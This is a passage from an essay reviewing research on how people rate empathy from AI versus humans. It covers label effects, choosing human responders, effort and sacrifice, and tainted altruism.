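| Connection to the responder | +0.64 | −0.93 | −0.29 |

The label mattered least for accuracy and most for connection. A reader can check accuracy against what she said, but feeling connected requires someone to feel connected to.

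*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar effect in nine studies with 6,282 people. An AI wrote all the replies, and only the label varied. In the first study, participants described a recent emotional experience and waited 60 seconds for a reply supposedly from either an AI or another participant. Those who believed a person had replied rated the reply as more empathic (*d* = 0.34) and reported more shared warmth and trust (*d* = 0.43).

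*Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al.* (Zhao, 2025) repeated the study with a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The label's effect on empathy was 0.47 among the 272 people in the final sample. The label clearly changed how far they thought the responder shared their feelings and cared about them, but it had a smaller and statistically uncertain effect on how well they thought the responder understood them. This fits Rubin and colleagues' finding that the label mattered mainly for replies that emphasised sharing feelings and caring.

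Partial help from an AI can also make a message seem less caring. Rubin and colleagues found that participants rated a supposedly human reply lower if they suspected, without any prompting, that an AI had helped to write it. Zhao did not find a clear effect, possibly because the sample was smaller. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (2024), identical advice seemed more empathic with a human label than with an AI label (*d* = 0.27), and a label crediting both a human and an AI did no better than the AI label alone. Readers seem to want a person to have written the words, not just to have been involved.

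### When the machine seems more compassionate

Other studies seem to show the opposite. In *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025) asked 556 people in four studies to compare replies to short accounts of good and bad experiences. GPT-4 wrote one reply in each pair and a person wrote the other. In the first two studies, the human replies came from the five most compassionate of ten ordinary writers. In the other two, they came from trained volunteers at a crisis helpline in Toronto.

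Participants who didn't know who had written the replies rated the AI's as more compassionate than the humans'. When the researchers told them, the AI's lead shrank by more than half, from 0.65 to 0.27 points on a five-point scale against the ordinary writers and from 0.83 to 0.38 against the helpline volunteers.

These results are compatible with those of Yin and Rubin because the AI's wording raises ratings and the AI label lowers them. Rubin and colleagues used only AI-written replies, so their studies could detect only the label's effect. Ovsyannikova and colleagues labelled the replies truthfully, so their ratings reflect both effects. The wording had a larger effect than the label in their studies, whereas in Yin's the two effects nearly cancelled out in ratings of how heard people felt.

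The results may differ because Ovsyannikova's participants were judging replies to somebody else. They rated whether a reply "was compassionate", and a reader can agree that it was without believing that its author felt compassion, just as she can call music sad without believing the pianist is sad. Someone who has described her own trouble may care more about whether anyone was moved by it. The studies also used different AI systems and different human writers, so we can't be sure this explains the difference.

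Labels don't always have a clear effect even on feelings. Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, used 100 pieces of advice to a friend facing a possible break-up, half written by people and half by GPT-4. In their first experiment, the label had no clear effect on any rating among the 641 people who remained after the researchers excluded nearly a third of the original participants for not correctly recalling their instructions. In the second experiment, with 500 people, they repeated the label on every page. The AI label then slightly lowered ratings of overall quality and of whether the author seemed to share the friend's feelings.

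In both experiments, readers also rated the AI's advice higher than the human advice on whether the author "seems to be motivated to engage empathetically", even when they knew an AI had written it. This question is close to asking whether the author seems to have an altruistic motive. But the word "seems" is ambiguous, so participants may have been describing how the advice sounded rather than what they thought had produced it.

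### Choosing who will answer

Outside the laboratory, people usually choose whether to turn to a person or a chatbot. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026) reports four studies. In three of them, participants imagined themselves in a series of situations, such as finding that their father had died in his sleep. For each situation, they chose a reply from a deck labelled "HUMAN" or one labelled "AI", and the labels were accurate. They chose the human deck between 57 and 62 per cent of the time, but they rated the AI's replies as more empathic and said those replies made them feel more heard.

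In the fourth study, 148 people each wrote about six of their experiences and chose whether a person or an AI should answer each one. They chose a person 58 per cent of the time. The researchers then sent each participant up to two real replies, one from each source the participant had chosen, and participants again rated the AI's replies somewhat higher. This comparison leaves out everyone who always chose a person, and they might have liked the AI's replies less.

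The preference for people was therefore modest on average, and about a quarter of participants in the first and fourth studies chose the AI most of the time. Some people prefer a human much more strongly. Nautilus describes an experiment by Anat Perry, one of Rubin's co-authors, in which 40 per cent of participants were willing to wait up to two years for a human response.

People can choose to receive a reply from a person and then rate the AI's reply higher without contradicting themselves. Similarly, a parent may prefer her child's drawing to a better one by a professional illustrator because she wants something her child made for her.

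### Why a person's attention might count for more

Wenger and colleagues discuss one explanation of the label's effect that they attribute to Perry. Empathy takes effort, so a person who empathizes shows the recipient that she matters to him. A friend who answers a message at two in the morning has given up some sleep when he could have ignored the phone. Desmond Ong, a psychologist at the University of Texas, contrasts this with AI in the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*. An AI will send him a long reply at that hour and keep replying for as long as he needs, but it would do the same for anyone, so he can't infer that he matters to it.

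The friend's reply is also evidence of how he will act later. If he gave up sleep tonight, he will probably help when the recipient needs a lift to the hospital. On this account, the label matters because it changes what the recipient can reasonably infer from the same words.

The experiments support only part of this account. Wenger and colleagues found that replies seemed more empathic when participants thought more effort had gone into them, and in most of their studies this link was stronger when a person had written the reply. But participants thought the AI had put in more effort than the people had. They may have been judging how much work the text would have taken a person, or they may believe that machines try hard. Either way, effort alone can't explain why people preferred to hear from a person.

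Effort is also different from sacrifice, and perhaps people value that a human, unlike a machine, had other uses for the time. But the humans in these experiments gave up little. In Wenger's last study, they were strangers from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research.

The label's effect may instead reflect a general distrust of AI. In the study of medical advice, the AI label lowered ratings of reliability and empathy by almost the same amount, and reliability has little to do with whether anyone made a sacrifice. Researchers could separate the explanations by adding a third label that attributes the reply to a person whose job required him to answer every message. If people value attention because it is freely given, this label should lower their ratings towards those for the AI. If they simply distrust machines, it should make little difference.

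### Good deeds that also benefit the helper

People also judge human helpers by more than the good they do. *Tainted Altruism* (Newman and Cain, 2014) reports four experiments on acts that benefit both a charity and the person doing them. In the first, as TIME describes it, a man volunteers at a woman's workplace because he hopes to impress her. She works at a coffee shop in one version and at a homeless shelter in the other. Participants judged the man at the shelter more harshly, even though his motive was the same and only the shelter work helped people in need.

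Hazlitt's *Why We Prefer Shameless Selfishness to Tainted Altruism* reports another experiment, in which participants were harder on a business owner who gave millions to charity in the hope of good publicity than on one who spent the money on advertising. According to the abstract of *Tainted altruism*, the effect did not seem to result from people expecting the profit to come at the charity's expense.

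Newman argues in the Yale Daily News that when people hear of someone who does good and earns a profit, they wonder why he couldn't be "all-the-way good". They compare the donor with a saint, although they compare the advertiser with other advertisers. A different comparison can change the judgement, as in an experiment where people rated the clothing company Gap poorly when researchers reminded them that it kept half the profits from a charitable campaign. They rated it more highly if they also considered that Gap need not have given anything, according to *When Charitable Acts Are 'Tainted' by Personal Gain*, from the Association for Psychological Science.

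The donor's act did more good than the advertiser's, so this is a poor way to decide which we should want more of. But it shows that when people praise someone for helping, they are partly judging his motives. That fits the view that "altruistic" is a term of praise as well as a description.

An AI assistant's help may or may not seem tainted by self-interest. Someone who thinks only about the machine has no selfish motive to object to, but someone who thinks about the company behind it may see a kind message as a way to sell subscriptions, and resent it more than she would an advertisement. Newman and Cain's experiments don't show which view people will take, but they suggest that it depends on what people compare the help with, since a chatbot may seem cold compared with a devoted sister but generous compared with no help at all.

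Gratitude is usually a response to someone who meant well, and it often includes a wish to do something in return. The woman who won her appeal might bake her neighbour a cake or feel that she ought to help when the neighbour is ill, but it is hard to say what she could do for the assistant. Yin's six questions about feeling heard don't measure gratitude, because a person can feel understood and cared for without feeling that she owes anyone a favour.

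A better test might let people give up part of their payment to save the responder some tedious work. If they did this for a person but not for an AI that had comforted them equally well, they would seem to think they owed more for the person's help, even if both kinds of help had felt the same at the time.

### What people's reactions can establish

Feeling cared for is poor evidence that anyone cared. In Rubin's studies, many participants felt sympathy from a person they believed had replied to them, but an AI had written every reply. Their feelings were real, but no such person had read their story. People can also fail to recognise real care. *Do you feel like (A)I feel?*, a reply to Perry, points out that a parent's empathy keeps its value even if her child doesn't recognise it as genuine.

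In *Human-AI Interaction in Kidney Transplant Decision Support Systems*, an interview study with patients and the people supporting them, 26 of 36 participants presumed that empathy is uniquely human. This is good evidence about how they use the word, but it doesn't show whether a machine could have the motive.

Attitudes may also change as people get used to machines, which Festor and colleagues suggest as one reason their labels had so little effect. However, Zhao's replication in late 2025 found an effect at least as large as the original, so the label still mattered to at least some people.

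Familiarity with AI could also narrow the gap by making human messages seem less sincere. According to Hebrew University's *Why Human Empathy Still Matters in the Age of AI*, emotional connection may begin to disappear as people start assuming an AI wrote every message. A friend who spent an hour finding the right words might then get no more credit than a chatbot.
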